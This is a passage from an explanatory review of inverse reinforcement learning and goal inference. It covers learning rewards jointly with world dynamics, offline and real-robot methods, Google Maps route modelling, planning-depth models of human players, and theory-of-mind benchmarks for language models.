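An observer that can talk to the person can also ask questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or is too busy to attend to it.

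Their model gives every feature $i$ of a path, such as its distance from the laptop, its own level of attention $\beta_i$ as well as its own weight $\theta_i$ in the reward:

$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\text{path})\Big)$$

where $\phi_i$ is the value of the feature. Behaviour depends only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$, so a feature that matters a lot but gets little attention looks the same as one that matters little and gets full attention.

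Their robot therefore proceeds as follows:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations.
2. It compares this with simulations in which an agent either pursued the feature or ignored it. High variation suggests that the person did not control the feature.
3. It uses a language model's judgement of which features are likely to matter, so as not to ask about irrelevant ones.
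4. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take that feature into account.
5. It learns the reward from both sets, giving each demonstration more weight on the features the person was attending to.

In simulation, these targeted requests recovered the reward better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations. In a study with a physical robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations when told which feature the robot was unsure about than when given no guidance or shown the robot moving. The method still needs a list of candidate features, so it can't ask about a feature that neither its designers nor the language model listed.

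## Tests in which the observer must learn how the world works

Most of the observers described so far could look up what any action would lead to, including actions the agent never took. Someone watching a real person or robot usually has only a log of what happened, and a log of competent behaviour contains few of the alternatives. Suppose the woman always walks round the park on her way to the farther café. After a hundred trips, the observer knows the streets round the park well but knows nothing about the path through it, so he can't tell whether she dislikes the park or the path is a dead end. If he guesses wrongly about the path, the inferred reward will be wrong too, as the earlier formula for a wrong world model showed.

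The simplest way to learn transition probabilities is to count outcomes, adding one to each count so that no outcome gets a probability of zero. If an action has five possible outcomes and was tried 95 times with the same result each time, that outcome gets $96/100$, or 96%. For an action nobody tried, each outcome gets 20%, which is only a guess.

### Choices as evidence about the world

The woman's detour is itself evidence about the path. If she is usually in a hurry, she would probably use a good short cut. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, build this reasoning into IRL. Apart from the starting state, their log-likelihood has two terms for each recorded step:

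$$\log L = \sum_t \Big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t;\,r,p_A) + \log p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The first term measures how well the agent's reward and beliefs explain its choice, and the second how well the real dynamics explain what happened next. Counting uses only the second. If the observer assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct, so that $p_A = p$, both terms depend on the same transition probabilities. Choices can then tell the observer something about actions that are missing from the log. The algorithm works as follows:

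1. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting, and start from random reward weights.
2. Solve the agent's planning problem with these estimates to get a softmax policy.
3. Calculate how a small change in each reward weight and each transition parameter would alter that policy.
4. Adjust all of them together in the direction that makes the log more probable.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

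Herman and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated agent crossing a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, moves succeeded 80% of the time, and otherwise the agent drifted to one side. In forest, moves succeeded 30% of the time, so the agent had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of a square, which favoured roads, and one for reaching the goal. The observer had to estimate both weights, along with 45 transition parameters.

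The joint method needed far fewer demonstrations to predict the agent's behaviour than a standard method that relied on counted transitions, and it estimated the dynamics more accurately. It also predicted behaviour better when the researchers applied the estimated reward and dynamics to a second satellite image.

The test was favourable to the method in two ways: the agent knew the true dynamics, as the observer assumed, and the reward could depend only on brightness and the goal. If each square could have had its own reward, an aversion to certain squares could have explained the detours as well as difficult ground did. The reported comparisons cover behaviour, policies and dynamics, but not the accuracy of the two estimated reward weights.

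The inference is easier when the observer already knows the reward. Reddy and colleagues used known rewards to find out what people wrongly believed. Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2023), in *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings*, instead assume that an expert, such as a clinician, is nearly always right, and use the expert's choices to learn about the world. If $V(s)$ is the value of following the expert from state $s$, any action the expert never takes there must satisfy

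$$r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s') < V(s) - \epsilon$$

Their method draws possible transition probabilities that are consistent with the counts and discards any that break this rule. Suppose following the expert is worth 8, and an action the expert never takes gives an immediate reward of −1 and leads to a state worth either 12 or 5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the better outcome must have a probability below about 63%, even though nobody has tried the action. But if the immediate reward might be −5 instead of −1, the rule excludes nothing. An observer who knows neither the reward nor the probability can explain the expert's choice by a low value of either, and needs further assumptions to separate them.

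### Planning inside a learned model, with a penalty

Other people's walks could show where the park path leads, even if the woman never uses it. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, combine expert demonstrations with a separate, more varied set of recorded transitions. Their method is *offline*, meaning that it works from fixed recordings and never tries anything in the real environment:

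1. Train several neural networks on the recorded transitions. Each predicts the next state as a bell curve, with its own estimate of the spread.
2. Give every state and action a penalty that grows with the networks' uncertainty. The experiments used the largest spread that any network predicted.
3. Improve a simulated agent's policy slightly inside the learned model, using the current reward minus the penalty.
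4. Compare the simulated agent's behaviour with the demonstrations and adjust the reward.
5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4.

The adjustment in step 4 follows the gradient

$$E_{\text{demonstrations}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - E_{\text{simulations}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

It raises the reward where the expert went and lowers it where the simulated agent goes. The taxi-driver method has the same gradient but calculates the average over the agent's behaviour exactly from a road map, whereas Zeng and colleagues estimate it from simulated runs.

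They tested the method on three simulated robots, with 5,000 expert demonstrations for each. The recorded transitions came from moderately skilled behaviour ("medium"), from a learner's earlier attempts ("replay"), or from a mixture of moderate and expert behaviour ("mixed"). The table shows each method's score as a share of the expert's. The two imitation methods used only the expert demonstrations, so they have one score per robot:

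| Robot | IRL, medium | IRL, replay | IRL, mixed | Behaviour cloning | ValueDICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 63% | 76% | 92% | 37% | 9% |
| Hopper | 70% | 87% | 95% | 80% | 88% |
| Walker2d | 74% | 74% | 78% | 43% | 59% |

*Behaviour cloning* is the basic form of imitation learning, and ValueDICE is a more elaborate one. IRL did best when the recorded transitions included expert behaviour, as the accompanying theory predicts. On Hopper with the medium data, it did worse than either imitation method.

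According to that theory, the recorded transitions need to cover only the states and actions that the expert visits. With enough of them, the inferred reward explains the expert's behaviour almost as well as the best available reward. Halving the permitted shortfall in fit requires four times as many transitions.

The observer can do without data on the alternatives because the theorem concerns how well a reward explains behaviour. The "best available reward" is the best one for an agent that plans inside the learned model and avoids whatever the model is uncertain about. If no one in the recordings walks through the park, the penalty for uncertainty may explain the woman's detour by itself. The observer then has no reason to infer that she dislikes the park, even if she does. The theorem still holds, because the simulated agent also walks round the park.

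### Repairing models that planners exploit

A penalty steers the simulated agent away from doubtful parts of the model without correcting them. It also works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, show how misleading a model's predictions can be. They gave planners a goal image and ran each plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In a task called Wall, where the agent has to pass through a door, the model predicted steadily better results as the search went on, but the plan's success rate fell from 56% of problems after 11 rounds to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

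They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of these, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that a plan found earlier in the search had solved. The model's predicted cost was almost useless for telling which plans had gone wrong. Restricting actions to the range in the training data helped on the Wall task but lowered the success rate on two others.

Their repair, the *round-trip check*, tests whether a plan's actions match the movements it predicts. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that would lead from one to the other. The planner penalises the plan if this estimate differs from the plan's own action. Their models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only the sum of each set. On Wall, it raised the final success rate from 39%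 to 76% without retraining the model, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. Some of the position labels had disagreed with the images, and retraining the model on corrected labels gave 82%.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) changes the model instead, by training it on small alterations to its inputs chosen to make its predictions as bad as possible. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people. A person who couldn't demonstrate a task may still notice an object passing through a wall. Their method shows someone two imagined movements, $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$, asks which is more physically realistic, and models the answer as

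$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\ell(\sigma^1)-\ell(\sigma^0)\big)}$$

where $\ell$ is the log-probability that the world model gives to a movement. Training on the answers makes realistic movements more probable under the model. The method mostly asks about situations where several versions of the model disagree.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, 1,600 answers raised the share of transitions the model predicted correctly from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would do. To learn a model from scratch, the basic version of the method needed about a million answers to match 1,000 recorded transitions.

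The wording of the question affects which preferences the observer infers. A person who is asked which of two routes is *better* may choose one that cuts through a wall because it is faster, and the observer would then learn to reward an impossible shortcut. Asking which route is more *realistic* keeps evidence about how the world works separate from evidence about what people want.

No repair is likely to remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the real world ranks them the other way round. It proves that when the set of policies is large enough, every model is exploitable except those that rank all policies correctly or rate them all equally. It also proves that a wrong reward in the true environment could produce any such reversal. An observer who sees the wrong policy ranked first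 therefore can't tell from the ranking alone whether to correct the model or the reward. If small errors are acceptable, planning over a short enough horizon avoids the problem.

All three repair studies measure planning or prediction, so the effect of these repairs on inferred rewards remains untested. The two repairs that change the model are also meant to bring it closer to the real world, not to the agent's beliefs.

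### Learning on a real robot

A robot can also fill the gaps in its recordings by trying things out. Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026), in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, developed a method called MPAIL2 at the University of Washington. It starts with a few demonstrations that show what happened but not which commands the operator gave. For the pick-and-place task, there were ten, consisting of camera images and readings from the arm. The robot starts with untrained networks and learns as follows:

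1. An encoder and a dynamics network learn from the robot's own attempts how its actions change the latent state.
2. A reward network scores each change of state. Training raises the scores of changes in the demonstrations and lowers those of changes in the robot's own attempts.
3. A value network estimates the reward beyond the end of a plan, and a policy network learns to suggest plans.
4. Before each action, a sampling planner of the kind described earlier simulates 512 sequences of seven actions in each of five rounds.
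5. The robot stores what happened and updates all the networks.

The demonstrations don't need action labels because the reward depends only on how the state changes. The robot learns from its own experience which commands produce high-reward changes.

Han and colleagues trained each method three times per task on real robot arms and tested it on 50 trials. They compared MPAIL2 with behaviour cloning, which also had the operator's actions, and with a reinforcement learning method that had the actions and a reward signal. All methods had the same demonstrations, and those that learned by trial and error had the same number of attempts:

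| Method | Pick-and-place | Pushing a block | Mug on plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2, best saved version | 82% | 100% | 55% |
| MPAIL2, final version | 68% | 62% | 35% |
| Without planning, best version | 16% | 64% | 4% |
| Without planning or a dynamics network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Behaviour cloning | 12% | 94% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MPAIL2 reached an 82% success rate on pick-and-place after less than 40 minutes of training, including the time to reset the objects. That is the score of the best version, which the researchers chose afterwards by testing copies saved every ten episodes. The final version scored 68%, which is a better guide to what someone without success labels could expect, because they would have to use that version. On the block-pushing task, the final version did much worse than behaviour cloning.

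Reinforcement learning scored 0% because it had a very small training budget and an untrained image encoder. The same method reached 60% in a simulated pushing task where it received exact positions instead of images. The comparison shows that MPAIL2 learns much faster from images, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't do these tasks.

The versions with parts removed are more informative, because they share most of MPAIL2's design. Removing the planner cut pick-and-place success from 82% to 16%, and removing the dynamics network as well cut it to zero. The differences were smaller in simulation, where training lasted longer. There, the three versions finished at 50%, 41% and 33% on the same task, with wide variation between runs. The model and planner may therefore mostly make learning faster.

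The planner also became less useful as training went on. In a simulated pushing task, the full system succeeded 70% of the time after 200 rounds of training, compared with 36% for the policy network alone. After 500 rounds, the full system succeeded 34% of the time and the policy network alone 63%. Han and colleagues conclude that planning helps most while the reward is still changing, because the policy takes time to catch up.

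Learning one task helped the robot learn another. After learning to push a block one way, it took 60 episodes to reach its best result pushing the other way, compared with 140 from scratch. It learned about as well when the researchers kept only the encoder and dynamics network and reset the reward, value and policy. Its knowledge of how blocks move carried over to a different goal, as expected if it had learned the world's dynamics separately from what the demonstrator wants.

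### Task success versus reward recovery

A learned reward can be good enough to train a robot to put a block in the right place and still differ a great deal from the demonstrator's reward. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the learner's behaviour with the expert's and, separately, the estimated reward parameters with the true ones. Other papers use behaviour as a stand-in for reward accuracy. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents success rates in a maze and the number of completed kitchen tasks as "reward-recovery results". Zeng and colleagues judge their reward by using it to label another set of recordings and training a new policy on them. This is a harder test than imitation, but it still measures success at the task.

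Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *EvIL*, used rewards from modern IRL methods to train new agents from scratch. These agents consistently did much worse than the expert, even in the environment where the demonstrations came from. The IRL methods save time by alternating small updates to the reward and the policy, so by the end the reward only has to correct a policy that is already nearly right, and it may not help an untrained agent. Averaging several reward networks, occasionally resetting the policy during training and using a more stable training objective all helped.

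Han and colleagues compared two versions of MPAIL2 on a simulated pushing task, one that learned a reward for changes of state and one that learned a reward for states and actions. The robots succeeded equally often with both. Late in training, the first reward still ranked the robot's attempts partly in line with the true reward (rank correlation 0.27), while the second did no better than chance (0.00). By then the robot moved much like the demonstrator in both good and bad attempts, so its actions no longer showed which attempts had gone well.

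A researcher who knows the true reward can compare it directly with the inferred one. On the Hopper robot, *IQ-Learn* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.99 between the two. *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning* (2024) also finds a positive correlation on a simulated running robot, over five runs by the trained agent. Such runs rarely include serious mistakes, so they provide little evidence about how the inferred reward would score such mistakes.

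Correlation can also be misleadingly low. Suppose a three-step task has true rewards of 0, 0 and 10, and an observer infers 4, 4 and 2. The correlation is −1, even though both sets of rewards add up to 10. If the inferred reward differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, Skalse and Abate's standardised distance between them is zero, however low the correlation.

A high correlation can also occur without any learning. On the real block-pushing task, Han and colleagues compared the average reward in each attempt with the block's final distance from the goal. After training, the reward was higher when the block ended closer to the goal, as it should be. But reward networks with random, untrained weights produced correlations of similar size, because almost any function of the camera image changes with the block's position. Training only corrected the direction of the relationship,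 which was as likely to be wrong as right in the untrained networks.

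## Models fitted to the recorded choices of real people

Researchers cannot directly observe a real person's true reward, even in a laboratory game with published scoring rules. A player who earns points for crossing a road quickly may also enjoy near misses or hate standing still. Researchers therefore usually test how well a model predicts choices held out from fitting. They may also compare the inferred preferences with a separate measure of the same people, such as a questionnaire. The hardest check to arrange is to predict what people will do after their circumstances change, and then see whether they do it.

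### Route choices on Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) applies IRL to the whole world's roads. It uses 110 million trips people made with the app's navigation on, compared with 25 drivers in the Pittsburgh taxi study. The model gives each road segment a reward, which works like a toll. A standard route-finding program can use the same rewards for any destination, whereas a model that imitated drivers' turns directly would need separate turn probabilities for each destination.

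Softmax choice over every possible route is slow to compute on a network with 200 million states. The team's planner, *Receding Horizon Inverse Planning*, limits it to the next $H$ steps. The planner starts from $V_0(s)$, the total reward of the single best route from segment $s$ to the destination, and then works backwards $H$ times:

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{h-1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_h(s,a)$$

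The modelled driver makes $H$ softmax choices and then follows the best route for the rest of the trip. The horizon limits how many alternatives the driver weighs, but the destination always counts, however far away it is. In the earlier example of three equally good routes, the road that two of them share gets a probability of two thirds if they split within the horizon, and one half if they split later.

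With a horizon of ten steps, the model predicted routes most accurately and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy method. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan as the model does, comparing many routes nearby and only approximating the rest. The difference in accuracy is too small to be much evidence for this, since the model got 50.3% of car routes right in the test cities and maximum entropy got 50.1%.

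The model's route exactly matched the driven route for 50% of car trips worldwide, up from 43% with a hand-tuned baseline, a relative gain of 16%. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of cities, exact matches rose from 45% to 56%, a relative gain of 24%. The average overlap between the model's routes and the driven ones rose less, from 69% to 72% for cars worldwide.

Most of the gain came from making the reward more flexible. These are the exact matches in the test cities, where every row after the first uses the limited-horizon planner:

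| Reward | Parameters worldwide | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned baseline | – | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Separate adjustment for each segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus adjustments | 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Some of those adjustments make up for errors in the observer's world model rather than reflect taste. In Nottingham, the map wrongly listed a street as private because it has a gate, although the gate never closes. The fitted model cancelled the resulting penalty with a large positive adjustment to that segment, which improved the predictions. But if someone corrected the map and kept the adjustment, the street would look more attractive than it is.

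Barnes and colleagues also tested each region's model in other regions, where it was less accurate. They attribute this to local preferences, though local map errors could have the same effect. Because everyone in the data was using navigation, some routes probably reflect what the app suggested. The team acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that don't match users' true preferences, even after their efforts to remove poor demonstrations.

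### Planning depth in simulated traffic

Kim and colleagues made the planner more flexible instead. Their method, *State-Conditional Adversarial IRL* (SC-AIRL), lets planning depth vary with the situation. They used two computer games:

- In the first, 52 people steered a figure across busy roads with a 30-second limit. They earned points for progress and for time left over, and lost 100 to 1,000 points if a car hit them.
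- In the second, which came from an existing public dataset, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane highway. Points accumulated with the square of their speed, and 72% of the episodes ended in a crash.

The researchers fitted a separate model to each participant:

1. Four policies, one for each planning depth, play the game.
2. A reward network learns to tell their actions from the participant's. Training raises the reward of actions typical of the participant and lowers the reward of actions typical of the policies.
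3. The policy for depth $h$ trains on this shared reward, crediting each action with the next $h$ steps and a learned estimate of the rest.
4. After thousands of repetitions, the researchers freeze the reward and the policies.
5. They then fit a *router*, a small network that gives each depth a probability $p(h|s)$ in each state, so that the mixture $\sum_h p(h|s)\,\pi_h(a|s)$ predicts the participant's actions as well as possible.

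"Depth" has a looser meaning here than in the laboratory studies of planning, because it affects only how the policies train. They don't simulate anything when they act. Kim and colleagues show that if the learned estimates were perfect, every depth would give an action the same credit on average, so the policies differ only because the estimates are imperfect. The differences are still sensible, with deeper policies braking more on the highway. The deepest crashed in about 78% of episodes there, compared with 87% for the shallowest.

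The main test was how often a model's likeliest action was the one the participant took, on maps and traffic scenarios that the researchers had held back:

| Model | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One planning depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| SC-AIRL | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Behaviour cloning, which infers no reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

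SC-AIRL predicted actions better than the other methods that infer a reward, but worse than plain imitation. The highway scores are also less impressive than they look, because participants left the controls alone in 79.4% of the held-out steps. A model that always predicted "do nothing" would have beaten SC-AIRL.

Imitation had less of an advantage when the models played whole crossings by themselves. People succeeded in 52% of the held-out crossings. SC-AIRL's success rate was about 8 percentage points higher than theirs, and standard adversarial IRL's was 27 points higher. Behaviour cloning's success rate was 14 points lower than people's when it sampled its actions and 8 points higher when it always took the most likely action.

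### Links with anxiety and impulsivity

Participants had also filled in questionnaires, which gave Kim and colleagues something to compare with the inferred depths. They tested whether anxiety was related to how much a person's depth varied with the situation, and whether motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking, was related to how far the depth shifted near a vehicle. In the table, $p$ is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated:

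| Comparison | Correlation | After allowing for game score |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in depth and anxiety, crossing | −0.295 ($p$ = 0.033) | −0.225 ($p$ = 0.108) |
| Shift near vehicles and impulsivity, crossing | −0.175 ($p$ = 0.214) | −0.245 ($p$ = 0.080) |
| Shift near vehicles and impulsivity, highway | +0.290 ($p$ = 0.048) | +0.423 ($p$ = 0.003) |

The opposite signs in the last two rows are consistent with each other. Near vehicles, participants as a group shifted towards shallower policies in the crossing game and deeper ones in the highway game. In both games, the more impulsive participants tended to shift further in the group's direction.

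The link with anxiety is fragile. A correlation of −0.295 accounts for about 9% of the variation in participants' ranks. When the researchers refitted the router to simulated participants whose mixture of depths never changed with the situation, the correlation was still −0.24, so the link may reflect which depths a person used overall rather than how they adapted those depths to the situation. The link also depends on how long the router trains. A version that stopped training earlier predicted new choices slightly better, but its correlation with anxiety was only −0.08.

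The strongest link is between impulsivity and the depth shifts on the highway, but the depth shifts are an unreliable measure. When the researchers retrained the model from a different starting point, the two sets of depth shifts ranked the participants very differently, with a correlation of about 0.2. They reduced this noise by averaging three runs. The link still needs to be confirmed in a new group of drivers. Confirmation would support only the inferred depths, because the researchers didn't compare the inferred rewards with the questionnaires.

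### Inferring what a forager believes and wants

In both studies so far, the modelled person plans with the same road map or game simulator as the observer. *Inverse rational control*, the method tested on the firefly task, infers the agent's world model and reward together. It assumes that the agent plans well given its understanding of the world. The observer solves the planning problem under different beliefs and rewards and looks for the combination that makes the recorded actions most probable.

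Suppose a forager picks a bush bare and returns five hours later. She sets out as soon as the chance of ripe berries, multiplied by their value, makes up for the effort of the walk. If she thinks the berries have a 10% chance of ripening each hour, she expects a 41% chance of ripe berries after five hours, so she must weigh the effort at 41% of their value. If she thinks the hourly chance is 20%, she must weigh it at 67%. Her five-hour wait fits both explanations, and observing more five-hour waits would not show which is right.

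Changing the walk can distinguish the two accounts. If a fallen tree makes the walk take 50% more effort, the first account predicts that she will wait about nine hours, whereas the second predicts that she will never go back, because the effort now slightly outweighs the value of the berries.

The firefly test used simulated agents, whose beliefs and rewards the researchers had set. Nobody knows a real person's beliefs and rewards, but an observer can sometimes reasonably assume what the person wants. For example, in a tennis study that Rawat and Rust cite, Anderson and colleagues (2025) argue that players choose serves poorly because they have distorted beliefs. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that servers want only to win the current game, since a player who was saving energy for the next game could seem to have mistaken beliefs about this one.

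### Predicting choices after a change

Harold Zurcher's bus engines show what a good fit can leave open. Suppose an engine is so worn that he will replace it either this year or next, and his records show that he does each half the time. One observer assumes that he looks ahead with a discount factor of 0.95, and another that he considers only this year's costs. Each can find a reward that reproduces the even split. Now suppose the price of an engine falls by $1,000, and the hidden terms in his reward have a scale of $1,000. The observers' models give these chances that he replaces the engine this year:

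| Assumption about Zurcher | One-year sale | Permanent price cut |
|---|---|---|
| He looks ahead | 73% | 51% |
| He considers only this year | 73% | 73% |

If he looks ahead, acting during a temporary sale saves him $1,000. If the price cut is permanent, he could save $1,000 by acting next year instead, which is worth $950 to him now, so acting now gains him only $50. Records from years when the price never changed can't show which observer is right, even if both models fit those records closely.

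Predictions about new taxes or subsidies usually go unchecked, as with the Danish car taxes, but a field experiment can test them. Todd and Wolpin (2006) studied a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. They fitted a model to the control group, which received no payments. These families still gave up a child's wages when the child went to school, and wages varied, so their choices gave some evidence of how families would respond to payments. Rawat and Rust report that the model accurately predicted how the payments changed behaviour in the treatment group.

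They say the same of Lee and colleagues (2026), who studied people reading fiction in instalments. After each episode, a reader either pays for the next one or stops. To separate a reader's enjoyment of an episode from the wish to find out what happens later, Lee and colleagues assume that stopping is worth zero, both now and afterwards. Their version of adversarial IRL learns a score

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

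where $g$ is the reward and $\Phi$ a shaping term. For a reader who stops, $g$ and $\Phi(s')$ are both zero, so the score is simply $-\Phi(s)$. That gives $\Phi$ for every episode, and subtracting the shaping terms from the score for reading on gives the reward. The fitted model predicts that a publisher would keep more readers and earn more by making the weaker episodes free and charging for the most gripping ones. The assumption about stopping could still be wrong, for instance if readers who give up on one series start another that they like better.

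Even a successful prediction may not show that the reward is right, because potential shaping with any function $\Phi$ gives another reward that fits softmax behaviour equally well. A subsidy or a price cut adds the same known amount to both rewards and leaves the shaping terms between them unchanged, so both predict the same response. If the change affects the transition probabilities instead, turning $p_A$ into $p'_A$, the shaping terms no longer cancel. The observer then predicts behaviour from a reward that is effectively wrong by

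$$\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p_A(s'|s,a) - p'_A(s'|s,a)\big]\,\Phi(s')$$

A correct prediction about cheaper engines would therefore support an observer's assumptions about how Zurcher plans and how much money matters to him, but it couldn't distinguish between these rewards. An observer could distinguish between them by moving his buses to hilly routes, where engines wear out faster, and seeing how his choices change. Drawing on work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021), Rawat and Rust similarly distinguish predictions that hold even when the data don't determine the reward from those that depend on assumptions that are hard to verify.

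### Whether better predictions mean truer preferences

SC-AIRL predicts people's choices much better than standard adversarial IRL, but most of the improvement probably comes from its more flexible planner rather than a better estimate of what they want. On the highway, SC-AIRL has about four times as many parameters. The two methods infer very similar rewards, with an average correlation of 0.75 in the crossing game and 0.86 on the highway. Repeated runs of SC-AIRL produce rewards that correlate only slightly better with each other, at 0.80 and 0.87.

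The comparison with a fixed mixture partly answers this objection. That version uses the same networks but chooses the mixture of depths once per episode, and it predicts less accurately. Extra parameters alone therefore don't explain the gain, and choosing the depth from moment to moment helps. But both versions share a reward, so comparing them can't show whether that reward is right.

A second reply is that the inferred reward does more than copy behaviour. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing game into ten kinds of situation by whether the participant was on the road and how close the nearest car was. The inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, yet participants waited more often than they moved forward in six. This fits the common-sense view that people want to get across and wait because crossing might be dangerous. However, the researchers also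 trained the policies with a collision penalty they had set by hand, which may account for some of the waiting.

A better planner can plausibly lead to a better reward, because the reward no longer has to make up for the planner's mistakes, but this isn't guaranteed. In Shah and colleagues' tests on simulated agents, the observer that predicted actions best had inferred rewards that were almost useless. The Nottingham gate is a milder case with real drivers, where predictions improved because the reward included something that was not a preference.

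Kim and colleagues don't treat their reward as the participants' true one, or use it to predict behaviour in a game that works differently. They propose testing the inferred planning depths by putting participants under time pressure. Testing the reward would require changing how the game works, for example by making the cars move faster, and predicting behaviour before anyone plays the new version.

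## Benchmarks of language models and trained networks that infer goals

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with an answer key. Researchers can write a key for goal inference because they script the agents or invent the stories, so they don't have to guess the goals as they would with real drivers or game players. Many of these benchmarks have "ToM" in their names, short for *theory of mind*, the psychologists' term for the ability to work out what other people want and believe.

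The simplest way to take such a test is to give a language model the description and ask for the answer. Inverse planning is more complicated because it needs the probability of each action under each goal, which can come from a conventional planner, a language model or a network trained on recorded behaviour. Language models have improved so fast that most comparisons from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. The important question now is whether inverse planning still improves on asking a language model directly.

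### Translating a story for a conventional planner

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, used stories about a game show. Alice is on an obstacle course with a gold, a silver and a bronze trophy, some of them behind locked doors. The reader learns a few of her moves and judges which trophy she is after. NIPE does this as follows:

1. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, translates the sentences into code after seeing two or three examples. Sentences about the layout become constraints on a map, and rules about keys become conditions for opening a door.
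2. The program draws a map that meets the constraints.
3. A search algorithm finds the cheapest route to each trophy from every position Alice passes through.
4. Softmax choice turns the costs into probabilities for her moves, and Bayes' rule gives the posterior.

In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver three steps south and the bronze five steps south. She walks four steps south. NIPE's prior probability for each trophy is inversely proportional to its distance, so bronze starts at 19%. With $\beta = 1$ and no penalty for picking up a trophy, her first three steps nearly rule out gold and leave silver at 62% and bronze at 37%. The fourth step takes her past the silver trophy and raises bronze to 83%. People also chose bronze, but GPT-3.5 and its successor GPT-4 favoured silver when asked directly.

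Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers had a correlation of 0.93 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 alone. NIPE used GPT-3.5 to translate the stories into code, which GPT-3.5 did well enough even though it could hardly do the whole task by itself. GPT-4 did worst on stories with the unusual rule that a key opens only doors of a *different* colour. NIPE had no trouble with this rule, because the rule changes only one condition in the code and the planner works out the consequences.

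The comparison somewhat favoured NIPE, because its translator was given worked examples, while the unaided models were given neither examples nor instructions to reason step by step. Ying and colleagues also excluded six participants who seldom agreed with the majority, which makes the human ratings look more uniform than they were.

### A language model in place of the planner

Planning for every possible goal is slow in a home full of objects. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using a language model to estimate how likely each action is. Its benchmark has 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things at home, with text that fills in what the camera misses. The 600 questions, half about beliefs and half about goals, each have two possible answers. In one, Mary opens a kitchen cabinet containing a bag of chips and closes it without taking anything, and the choice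 is whether she is more likely to be looking for the chips or for a condiment bottle.

Their method, BIP-ALM, works like this:

1. Convert the video and text into a list of facts and actions.
2. Turn the two answers into two hypotheses about the person's goal and belief.
3. Work out what the person could have seen at each step, and so what they would have believed.
4. Ask a language model how probable each action is, given that goal and belief.
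5. Multiply the probabilities and pick the hypothesis with the larger product.

Step 4 involves no searching ahead. Jin and colleagues had fine-tuned the language model on 1,000 other simulated videos, so it had learned which actions tend to go with which goals. Its knowledge of how homes work is in its parameters, where it is hard to inspect.

In 2024, people got 93% of the questions right, BIP-ALM 77% and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that takes images, 44%. On questions like the one about Mary, GPT-4V scored 4%. Guessing would score 50%, so the model made the same mistake nearly every time. Jin and colleagues suggest that it inferred that the goal was something inside the cabinet the person had just closed.

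*MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which two people talk to each other, and a method called LIMP. Suppose Jessica tells Kevin that a magazine is in the bedroom cabinet, and he finds nothing there. She was trying to help if she believed what she said, but was probably misleading him if she believed the magazine was on the table. LIMP therefore models what a person believes, whether they want to help or hinder, and what they think the other person wants. A language model then estimates the probability of both actions and remarks.

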